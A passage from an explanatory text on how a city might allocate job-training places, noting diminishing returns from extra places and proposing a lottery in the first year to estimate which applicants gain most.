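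If everyone who wants training can have it, there are no rejections to equalize and no screener to share. In this example, though, the second 100 places lead to only five more jobs, and the city might do more good by spending the money elsewhere. The city also may not know who gains most, because records of past trainees don't show how they would have fared without the course. If it allocated the first year's places by lottery, it could compare applicants who got a place with those who didn't, and estimate the gain for each kind of applicant before allocating the next year's places.
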